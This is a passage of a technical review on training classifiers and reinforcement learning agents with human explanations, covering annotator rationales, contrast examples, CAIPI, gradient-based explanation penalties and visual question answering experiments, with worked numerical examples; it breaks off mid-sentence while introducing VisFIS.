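# Learning from Human Explanations and Feature Annotations, from Classifiers to Reinforcement Learning

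## What people tell a learner beyond the label

Learning from human explanations means training a model on a person's reasons as well as their right answers. Suppose a program that is learning to drive brakes at a junction. The trainer marks the action "good", then draws a box around the stop sign in the camera image to show the reason for braking. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* and point out that drawing the box takes no more expertise than marking the action. A trainer who could not name the best steering angle can still tell that braking was right and which object made it right.

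A trainer who says only "good" when the car brakes hasn't told the learner what made braking right. The image may have shown a pedestrian on the kerb, a white line across the road and a dashboard light that comes on with the brake. Each of these is a feature, meaning any part or property of an input that a model can use, and the trainer's verdict fits all of them equally well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a model that copies a human driver from recordings and learns to brake only when the dashboard light is on. It fits the recordings well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and so can't prompt the model to start.

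### What a classifier learns from

In supervised classification, a model learns to map inputs to labels. The input might be a camera frame and the label "brake" or "drive on". For each frame, the model computes a probability for each label, and a loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the label a person gave. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If the correct label is "brake", the loss is 0.22 when the model gives it a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 when the model gives it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a training set. The developer then measures accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training.

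The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the label. Two models that both give "brake" a probability of 0.8 have the same loss, even if one relies on the stop sign and the other on the dashboard light. In this sense, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes bare labels as the minimum possible supervision for a task.

Standard practice assumes *independent data* and *fixed labels*. Data are independent when each example is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. The test set comes from the same distribution, so developers treat a test score as a forecast of performance in use. A label is fixed when the training target for an input stays the same however the model changes, so a frame labeled "brake" on the first pass through the data keeps that label on every later pass.

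Under the first assumption, a wrong reason can go unnoticed for a long time. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a model can tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location in the picture. All three rules pass any test whose pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. A standard neural network trained on these pictures used location, whereas people use shape.

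### Learning to act

In reinforcement learning nobody has to supply the correct action. The agent observes a state, such as the current camera image, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

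return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate the best possible policy's Q-values from video game pixels. Much of the later work on explanations for agents builds on that design.

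Some invented numbers show how this works at the stop sign. Let γ be 0.9 and let the drive last three steps. Braking takes a little time, but the car then arrives safely, with rewards of −1, 0 and 10, so the return is −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Driving through on an empty road gives rewards of 1, 0 and 10, for a return of 9.1. If another car is crossing, driving through gives 1, 0 and −20, for a return of −15.2. If a car is crossing one time in ten, the Q-value of driving through is 0.9 × 9.1 + 0.1 × (−15.2) = 6.67, so braking is slightly better. But on nine drives out of ten, an agent that runs the sign collects more reward than one that stops, so an agent that learns only from rewards may need many drives to discover that braking is better. Like the label "brake", the value 7.1 also doesn't identify the sign as the reason to brake.

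A person can help such an agent with evaluative feedback, a "good" or "bad" for an action that the agent took. People can also demonstrate the task, or compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. Developers often use judgements of this sort to train a reward model, which scores the agent's behaviour in the person's place. These signals can all leave the same gap as a label. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, state it exactly for demonstrations. Their example is a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the distance is unimportant to the person, or the person was busy keeping the cup upright. In their model the probability that a person demonstrates a path τ follows

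P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much that feature truly matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much care the person took over it while demonstrating. The two unknowns enter only as a product. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ makes the recorded paths equally likely, and further demonstrations given with the same inattention will not settle the matter.

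### Forms and directions of explanation

A human explanation is any reason that a person gives for a judgement. The reason for braking could reach the program in several forms.

| Form | What the trainer does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | Marks the words "stop sign" in a written account of the drive | A 1 or a 0 for each word |
| Box on an image | Draws a rectangle around the sign | The corner, width and height of the rectangle |
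| Gaze | Looks at the sign while driving | A record of where the eyes rested |
| Feature comparison | Judges a slow approach to a junction better than a fast one | An ordering of two sets of features |
| Sentence | Writes that cars must stop at the sign even on an empty road | A string of words |

Text is the oldest and best-studied case. A rationale is a stretch of text that a person highlights as evidence for a label. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give an example from a dataset of sentence pairs, in which one sentence describes a blond child and the other gives the child brown hair. The label is "contradiction". The annotator highlighted "blond" and "brown", and also wrote that a blond child would not have brown hair. The written explanation conveys that the two colours exclude each other, which the highlights do not. Hartmann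 and Sonntag note that highlights can convey only which parts of the input matter. The same is true of boxes, since a box around a stop sign cannot convey that a police officer's signal overrides the sign. A sentence can convey this, but the developer then has to find a way to turn the words into a training signal.

Highlights and boxes are feature annotations, marks by which a person declares a feature relevant or irrelevant to a judgement. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) calls training on such marks "machine learning from explanations". A trainer who boxes the stop sign has marked it as relevant but has not declared the pedestrian irrelevant. A developer whose method treats everything outside the box as irrelevant, as the one by Guan and colleagues does, adds a claim that the trainer never made. That claim is often harmless, but it is wrong whenever the trainer stopped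 after marking the first good reason.

Recording gaze takes no extra effort from the trainer, but it requires eye-tracking equipment, and people look at many things that have no bearing on what they do next. Feature comparisons are newer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) distinguish six kinds of feedback for reinforcement learning in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Four concern particular stretches of behaviour: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two concern features in general, either a value for a set of features or a preference between two sets. In their experiments, a program simulating a human trainer generated all six from the true reward, so the results show how useful such information is when it is accurate, but not how accurately people would give it.

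Researchers differ on how far to trust people's explanations. Guan and colleagues expect anyone who can judge an action to be able to point to the objects that informed the judgement. Hartmann and Sonntag report a more sceptical view from earlier work, that explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling and that a person may give a correct label but an invalid reason. The first view is surely right for a stop sign, but it is less likely to hold for a medical scan, where an expert may recognise a disease at a glance and struggle to say which features they relied on.

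Models can also explain their decisions to people. An attribution is a computed score of how much each input feature affected a model's output, and drawing the scores over an image produces a saliency map. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, note that research on explaining models has mostly left the user as a passive observer, while research on interactive training has mostly done without explanations. They survey attempts to combine the two. One early system, EluciDebug, sorted e-mail, showed the user which words drove each decision and let the user raise or lower a word's weight. A saliency map for the driving program would highlight the dashboard light, showing the trainer what to correct, and the trainer could then mark the light as irrelevant. Explanations and replies can also take other forms. Merker and colleagues' robot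 uses a sentence to name the feature it is uncertain about, and the person replies with new demonstrations that attend to that feature.

### Two uses of an explanation

People give explanations to a learner for two purposes. One is to help it learn from fewer examples. If the trainer points at the stop sign, the program doesn't need to see hundreds of junctions to learn that the pedestrians and white lines are irrelevant. Teso and colleagues write that a handful of explanations is often worth many labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small network on an artificial task. It reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples when annotations ruled out the irrelevant pixels, but needed almost 10,000 without annotations. The images had only 25 pixels each and the annotations were perfect, so we can't infer from these results how much a developer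 would gain on photographs. On the same task, a different annotation lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. It steered the network towards another rule that was equally valid but perhaps harder to learn.

Explanations also take time. In one study that Hartmann and Sonntag cite, annotators who highlighted their evidence took twice as long per document as those who only gave a label. At that rate, explanations save labour only if they more than halve the number of documents needed, so accuracy per hour of human work is a better measure than accuracy per example.

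The other purpose is to avoid a confound, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Ross and colleagues recall a model that hospitals might have used to decide which pneumonia patients needed care first. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. These patients were in fact at greater risk, but had done better in the records because they had received better care. More records from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem either, because those records share the confound. A doctor who marks asthma as the wrong reason for a low risk score adds information that the records lack.

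The two purposes call for different experiments. To find out whether explanations save examples, a researcher trains with and without them on data sets of increasing size and tests on more data of the same kind. That test cannot show whether explanations stop a model from relying on a confound. It may even make such an improvement look like a failure, since a model that gives up a feature which works in the training data can lose accuracy on similar data. To measure that improvement, the researcher needs test data that break the link between the confound and the answer, for example frames in which the dashboard light is masked from the driving program. Even a true explanation does not always help. Hartmann and Sonntag report from experiments on artificial data that an explanation helps only if the model can work out something relevant from the input and the explanation together that it could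 not work out as well from the input alone.

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which train on independent data with fixed labels. A driving agent has neither, because its actions affect which frames it sees next and its training targets may depend on its current estimates. Mnih and colleagues described both differences when they applied deep networks to reinforcement learning. The trainer's box around the stop sign looks the same in both settings, but it remains to be settled which parts of the classifier methods still work when the learner acts.

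## Turning highlighted evidence into extra training examples

An ordinary classifier trains on inputs and labels, so it cannot directly use a highlighted phrase. One solution is to turn each highlight into an extra training example, which any standard training program can read. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) did this for film reviews.

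### Contrast documents

An annotator who judges a film review positive highlights the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film. For each highlighted phrase, a program makes a copy of the review without that phrase. This copy, called a contrast example, contains less evidence for the verdict, so a good classifier should be less sure that it is positive. The copy may still be positive overall, so the method only requires the classifier to score it lower than the original by a margin μ.

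The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Let xᵢ be the list of words in review i, written as numbers, yᵢ its label (+1 or −1), vᵢⱼ the same review without its j-th rationale, and w the weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + C_contrast Σᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ

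subject to

yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

yᵢ(w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

with every ξ at least zero. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small. The first constraint is the usual one, that each review should score at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and ξᵢ measures how far it falls short. The second constraint is new and covers the contrast examples. C and C_contrast set the price of falling short on each.

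Dividing the second constraint by μ, and writing xᵢⱼ for (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ, gives

yᵢ(w · xᵢⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

which has the same form as the first. A standard SVM program can therefore treat xᵢⱼ as one more training example with the label yᵢ, at the price C_contrast. Only one detail needs care. An SVM usually adds a constant to every score, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the program has to leave it out for these extra examples.

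Take the invented review "An enchanting romance in Paris that shines despite a slow start". Suppose many positive reviews in the training set happen to mention Paris. Words missing from the table have a weight of zero.

| Word | Weight without rationales | Weight with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| shines | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| enchanting | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| romance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| slow | −0.2 | −0.2 |
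| Score of the review | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With the first set of weights, the review scores 1.2, which satisfies the ordinary constraint even though most of the score comes from "Paris". The annotator highlighted "shines" and "enchanting romance". Deleting "shines" lowers the score by 0.2, and deleting "enchanting romance" lowers it by 0.3. If μ is 0.5, both contrast constraints fail, with shortfalls ξ of 0.6 and 0.4. With the second set of weights, each deletion lowers the score by 0.5, so both constraints are satisfied. Once the highlighted words contribute more to the score, the term ½‖w‖² shrinks the weight of "Paris", although nobody marked it as irrelevant.

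To build the extra example for "shines", we subtract the contrast document from the review, which leaves only that word, and divide by 0.5, which gives it the value 2. Under the first weights, the example scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of 1. So for a linear classifier, a contrast document amounts to an extra document that contains only the highlighted words.

### What the highlights gained and cost

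The experiment used 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One of the researchers highlighted rationales in 1,800 reviews, on average 8.55 in each, and the other 200 reviews formed the test set. After training on 1,600 reviews, an ordinary SVM classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly, while the SVM with contrast examples classified 92.2% correctly. The gain is only about seven reviews out of 200, but it was statistically significant over nine overlapping training sets. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, accuracy was still 91.7%.

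Two of the paper's authors and two paid students took part in a separate study of 150 reviews. They marked between 5 and 11 rationales per review, and between 76% and 91% of each person's rationales overlapped with one that somebody else had marked. This measure is lenient because any overlap counted. Annotators sometimes marked the same phrase as evidence for opposite verdicts. One highlighted a sentence that began "Even with its numerous flaws" as a reason to call a review positive, and another highlighted part of it as a reason to call the same review negative.

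Three of the four annotators took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to give a label and rationales as to give a label alone. The fourth, a student who was very fast at labelling, took 4.5 times as long. Training on 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy, against 88.5% for 1,600 reviews with labels only, a difference of less than two test reviews. If highlighting doubles the time per review, the two sets take about the same time to annotate. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% in about three quarters of that time, so the best use of an annotator's time may be to highlight some reviews and only label the rest.

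It is less clear how much of the gain came from the annotator's judgement. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, repeated the experiment and got 88.56% without rationales and 91.61% with the human ones. When they instead used a random quarter of the sentences in each review as rationales, they got 90.00%, so nearly half of the improvement needed no human reasons. Rationales from an existing program for finding opinions did as well as the human ones, at 91.78%. The researchers also show how a true reason could mislead this classifier, using a positive review in which a human annotator highlighted "impossible to hate". A classifier that adds up word weights would have to treat "impossible" and "hate" together as signs of praise.

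### A model of the annotator

In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) stopped using copies with the highlighted text deleted and instead modelled how a person chooses what to highlight. They made the change because the earlier method worked only for SVMs and did not carry over to images. A word can be deleted from a review, but a pixel must have some colour, and there is usually no neutral colour to replace it with.

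Their training procedure maximises

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + C Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ, φ)

minus terms that keep the parameters small. Here θ holds the word weights of the classifier, rᵢ records which words of review i the annotator highlighted, and φ describes the annotator's habits. The first sum is ordinary training on labels. The second is high when the actual highlights are likely under the current weights. Since the model assumes that people tend to highlight words that strongly support the label, a highlight on "shines" becomes evidence that "shines" has a high weight. In one fitted model, a weight of 0.13 on "succeeds" multiplied the odds that the annotator would highlight it in a positive review by seven.

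People also highlight whole phrases and stop at commas. The parameters φ account for this, so the classifier need not give a high weight to every word highlighted along with the important ones. Zaidan and Eisner did not let φ record that an annotator often highlights a particular word, because the model could then have predicted the highlights without changing the classifier. They included the factor C because 100 reviews yield only 100 labels but about 74,000 decisions to highlight a word or not. Without it, the model became better at predicting highlights but worse at classifying reviews.

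With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, rationales raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points under this method and by 1 to 3 points under the contrast method. With more reviews from the original annotator, this method was still more accurate than the contrast method at every size tested, though the difference was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews.

### Labelling a feature, or changing it

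An annotator can also judge words without reading any reviews. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features Using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, showed people features from a fixed list and asked which class each one best indicates. A generalized expectation criterion is a term in the training objective that compares the model's average prediction over some set of examples with the value the developer expects. For example, if an annotator assigns "enchanting" to the positive class, the developer might expect 90% of reviews with that word to be positive. The term then penalises the model if its average prediction over unlabelled reviews containing "enchanting" is far from 90%, so training doesn't require any labelled reviews.

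Zaidan and Eisner doubted that people should judge features in this way. A word may be useful only in combination with another word. Annotators must also understand the features, which is hard when a feature is a filter in a vision system. Their annotations are also hard to reuse if a later researcher chooses different features. However, Zaidan and Eisner cite earlier evidence that people can quickly and fairly reliably tell useful words from randomly chosen ones, so the objection is weaker for simple text classifiers.

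Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, went back to particular examples but used the opposite kind of mark. Zaidan and colleagues remove a relevant feature and require the score to fall. The method of Teso and Kersting, CAIPI, changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the label. It works in a loop:

1. The program chooses an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows the user which features mattered most. It finds these with LIME, a technique that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around that one example.
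2. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the features that should not have mattered.
3. For each marked feature the program makes several copies of the example. It replaces the feature with a random value, another fixed value or a value from a different example of the same class.
4. The copies go into the training set with the original label, and the program trains the classifier again.

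In the film review, a user could mark Paris as irrelevant, and the program would add copies that replace Paris with Leeds or Lagos and keep the positive label. If a linear classifier gives the same score to two copies that differ only in one feature, that feature must have a weight of zero.

Teso and Kersting tested the generated copies on small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a patch in one corner whose shade depended on the label in the training set but was random in the test set. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture with a random patch raised this to 82%, and adding several copies raised it above the 85% obtained with a penalty on the model's attributions. The conditions were favourable because a program simulated the user and marked the patch correctly in every training picture, and because randomising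 the patch made the training pictures resemble the test pictures.

A second experiment shows that the type of classifier matters too. Every picture fitted two rules equally well, and the corrections were meant to steer the classifier towards one of them. They had little effect on an SVM that tends to spread its weight over many features, because it could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules. An SVM that favours a few large weights moved clearly towards the chosen rule.

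### How much feature feedback can save in theory

Experiments on reviews and clothing can't show how much a teacher's reasons could help at best. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, derived a guarantee for a simple kind of teaching. For example, a learner sees a seahorse, calls it a mammal and names a horse as the most similar animal it has seen. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water.

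The guarantee assumes that the animals fall into m groups. All animals in a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some feature is shared by every animal in one group and by none in the other. The learner keeps at most one rule per group, and each rule is a list of conditions. After the seahorse, it adds "does not live in water" to its rule for horses. Each mistake adds one condition to a rule, and each added condition permanently excludes another group, so a rule can have at most m conditions. With at most m rules, the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many features the animals have. In one run on 101 animals with 21 features, it made 14 mistakes.

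This counts mistakes, which is different from counting the examples that the learner needs to see. For the number of examples, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, point to other theoretical work in which marked features greatly reduce it in some situations. Their own paper deals with imperfect teaching. It allows k exceptions, such as a penguin or a platypus, for which the teacher's answers may not fit the groups. The learner now adds a condition only after the teacher has named the same feature more than s times for the same rule, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could lead to that feature. The bound becomes

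(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2).

For ten groups, the guaranteed maximum is 110 mistakes with no exceptions and 375 with five exceptions and s equal to 1. A few exceptions can therefore more than triple the maximum, though it still doesn't depend on the number of features.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and allowed any set of possible teachers. They constructed a problem that a learner can solve after a single mistake with feature feedback, but for which no finite limit on mistakes exists with labels alone. They also showed that feature feedback can leave a learner more exposed to a teacher's errors. If a problem is learnable from a perfect teacher with labels alone, a learner can still guarantee that its rate of mistakes will approach that of the best available rule when the teacher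 sometimes errs. With feature feedback, no learner can guarantee this for some problems, even ones that are easy with a perfect teacher.

### Where altered examples go wrong

Deleting "shines" from the film review leaves "An enchanting romance in Paris that despite a slow start". This does no harm to a classifier that only checks which words occur, like the one Zaidan and colleagues used. They warned that ungrammatical sentences might upset a system that also uses grammar, and suggested replacing the deleted words with a neutral symbol. Modern language models use word order. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) removed everything except the rationale from texts to see how a model's confidence changed. This often left incomplete sentences, on which the models behaved irregularly. Replacing the removed words with neutral symbols gave similar scores. Similar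 doubts arise for agents when researchers blur parts of a game screen or swap features between two behaviours that a person has compared.

CAIPI's copies can also have wrong labels. In the pneumonia example, a doctor would rightly reject asthma as a reason for a low risk score. CAIPI would then add copies of the patient's record with and without asthma, all labelled "low risk", and the classifier would learn that asthma makes no difference. The doctor meant that asthma raises the risk, but CAIPI can only record that it is irrelevant. Keeping the label is safe for a coloured patch in the corner of a picture, which we know has nothing to do with the clothing, but much less safe for a feature whose real effect does not show in the training data.

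### Results from 2025

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found that large language models became better at classification when their training included explanations. Random sequences of words in place of the explanations also improved accuracy, much as random sentences had helped in 2010. The paper suggests that the additional words keep a model from fitting the labels too closely. A gain over training on labels alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from the reasons, and experiments of this kind need a comparison with meaningless explanations.

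Kamp and colleagues compared four language models on six sets of texts, using an additional training term that pulled each model's attention towards the highlighted words, or rationales. This sometimes helped, for instance when BERT classified arguments about topics absent from its training data, but the results varied with the task and the model. Rationales that contained most of the evidence for a label were no more likely to improve classification than those that contained less of it.

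The closest modern test of highlights as extra examples comes from cancer records. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, trained language models to read a pathology report and identify which of 69 parts of the body the cancer began in. They started with 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 highlighted passages, each as a short document with its own label, or the same number of additional labelled reports. Macro F1, the second measure in the table, gives rare and common cancers equal weight.

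| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Macro F1, basic model | Accuracy, extended model | Macro F1, extended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding more reports gave better results than adding rationales on every measure. The full set of rationales clearly improved only the macro F1 of the extended model, which has an added mechanism for attending to phrases. Adding only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers generally lowered overall performance. The researchers conclude that annotators who want accuracy should label more reports. However, they compared equal numbers of rationales and reports, which may not take equal time to annotate. Reports averaged nearly 600 words and rationales 14, and the specialists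 who highlighted the rationales were already reading those reports to check their labels. Rationales may therefore compare better per hour of work.

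## Penalising a classifier for using features marked irrelevant

CAIPI can correct a classifier only after a developer decides what to replace the marked feature with. A random shade will do for a patch in the corner of a picture, but there is no obvious replacement for a patient's shoulder in an X-ray. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the training examples unchanged and adding a term to the loss. The term grows when the model's output is sensitive to a feature a person marked as irrelevant. This is an explanation penalty, and most later ones have the same form.

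### The input gradient and the loss

Training needs a measure of this sensitivity for every example at every step, so the measure has to be quick to compute. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. If making a pixel slightly brighter would change the probability of "brake" a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. Computing the gradients takes about as much work as making a prediction. For a picture of a handwritten digit, computing them took 0.000045 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME, the technique that CAIPI uses.

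The person's marks form a table A with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct label for example n, ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives label k, and θ holds the model's parameters. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the model for relying on features marked irrelevant. It sums the log-probabilities over the labels, takes the gradient with respect to each marked feature, and squares it. The third keeps the parameters small.

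If the trainer marks nothing in an example, its row of A is all zeros and it adds nothing to the second term, so the trainer can annotate just a few examples. If A is 1 everywhere, the term shrinks every gradient. Ross and colleagues note that shrinking every gradient can by itself improve a model's performance on new data, as research from 1992 had shown. A gain from the penalty may therefore not come from the annotations.

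A developer could instead increase the gradients on relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a confident model often should have small gradients. When a stop sign is in full view and the probability of "brake" is 0.999, making the sign slightly brighter should hardly change that probability. Zero is also a clear target for the gradient on an irrelevant feature, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant one should be. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the features marked irrelevant, since people's marks may be imprecise.

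### A worked example

Suppose the driving program has only two features, the stop sign x₁ and the dashboard light x₂, each equal to 1 when present. A logistic model gives "brake" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

and the trainer has marked the light as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to x₂ is (1 − p)w₂, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw₂. Their sum is (1 − 2p)w₂. The table compares three sets of weights on a frame that contains both the sign and the light.

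| w₁ (sign) | w₂ (light) | p | Label loss | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.56 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |

In the first row the gradient is (1 − 1.8) × 2 = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. The label loss is the same in all three rows, so only the penalty favours the model that ignores the light.

The model can also lower the penalty by becoming less certain. At p = 0.5 the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty vanishes even when w₂ is 2, although this is where a small change in the light changes p the most. The label loss discourages this uncertainty because it rises to 0.693 at p = 0.5. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient of the predicted label's log-probability alone, which does not vanish there. The results were comparable, though the sum over classes was slightly more stable.

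Any penalty on gradients has a second gap, because a gradient measures only the slope at the observed value of a feature. Suppose a network responds to the light through a unit whose output is flat near 0, flat near 1 and steep in between. Switching the light off could then change the decision, but the penalty would be small because the slope is close to zero whether the light is on or off. An invariance penalty, which changes the feature and compares the model's outputs, would capture the difference, but the developer would again have to choose a replacement value.

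### The first tests

Decoy MNIST consists of pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey swatch in a random corner. The swatch's shade indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Without annotations, a network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. When the swatches were marked as irrelevant in A, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on ordinary digits.

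To build the Iris-Cancer dataset, the researchers joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements from breast cancer data, so that a network could predict the label from either group. With only 100 examples, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test set. Its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. A network trained with a penalty on the flower measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

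On the third data set, the 25-pixel pictures, one annotation greatly reduced the number of training examples needed and another lowered accuracy. Two rules fitted these pictures: the four corners have the same colour, or the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. The helpful annotation marked everything except the corners as irrelevant. The harmful one marked only the corners, which ruled out the easy rule without indicating the other. Ross and colleagues suspect that the other rule is harder because, with four colours, the corners can match in four ways but the top pixels can differ in 24. A valid objection to one feature can therefore lower accuracy if the learner has too few examples to find an alternative.

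With more data, the network did change rules. It needed about 1,000 annotated examples, or only 50 when every training batch included some.

The developer also has to choose the weight λ₁. Developers usually pick the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-back data, but if those data share the confound, this favours a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size. That would give a λ₁ of about 0.04 in the first row of the worked example, whereas most of their experiments used 1,000. A weight ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one outweighed the label loss so heavily that the network's predictions were no better than guesses. The rule depends on the label loss staying fairly steady in size, which is not guaranteed in reinforcement learning.

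In each of these tests the researchers had planted the confound or knew the rules, so their marks were perfect. They also tried a procedure that needs no human marks, which trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another network. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the baseline accuracy. But on real data, a person would still have to judge which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

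### What other methods penalise

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives the general form of these methods as the label loss plus λ times the difference between the model's attributions and the person's explanation. The variants differ mainly in the attribution they use. Rieger and colleagues (2020) used contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the part due to everything else. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared GradMask with other methods. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between two labels' scores, before the model converts them to probabilities. In the logistic example that gradient is w₂, so the model can't lower the penalty by becoming less certain.

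Several variants come from visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question and chooses an answer. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) describes one of these, HINT (2019), and a related method, SCR. HINT ranks the regions of a picture by their gradients and penalises the model where this ranking differs from one based on human attention maps, which record where people looked for the answer. SCR, which needs no exact ranking, penalises the model when an unimportant region has a larger gradient than an important one, or when the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong answer even more.

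HINT compares human attention with gradients, not with the model's own attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to the later stages of the network. AttAlign directly pulls these weights towards the human scores. Reich and Schultz (2024) tested it and three other methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*.

Trainers can't express every objection by marking part of an image. If a model should ignore a car's colour, for example, a trainer can't mark the colour without marking the car. Stammer and colleagues (2021) therefore applied the penalty to concepts, such as an object's colour or shape. This requires a model that already represents its input in terms of such concepts. Teso and colleagues list the method among those that correct concept attributions through an added loss.

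### Do the annotations cause the gain?

Shrestha and colleagues studied HINT and SCR on the VQA-CP data set, in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. If most training questions that begin "What sport" are answered "tennis", a model can do well in training without using the picture, but will then do badly on the test. A standard model scored 40.1% on the test set, and earlier papers had reported that the two methods improved on this by 8 to 10 percentage points.

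To test whether the human scores caused these gains, Shrestha and colleagues replaced them. One version inverted the scores, so that training directed the model to the irrelevant regions. Another used random scores, and a third drew new random scores on every pass through the data. HINT reached 48.2% with the human scores and between 48.0% and 48.1% with the replacements. SCR reached 49.1% with the human scores and 49.1% or 49.2% with the replacements. None of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant.

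Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the annotations and trained the model, on 1% of the examples, both to give the right answer and to score every possible answer zero. The model reached 48.9% accuracy. They suggest that all these loss terms make the training set harder to fit, which weakens the learned link between the type of question and its usual answer. Training accuracy did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a related data set in which the usual answers stay the same between training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%.

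Models trained with the human scores based their correct answers on a relevant region more often than models trained with the replacement scores. Even with the human scores, though, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were based on a relevant region.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, answered with a method that passes the random-score test. VisFIS adds four terms to the label loss:

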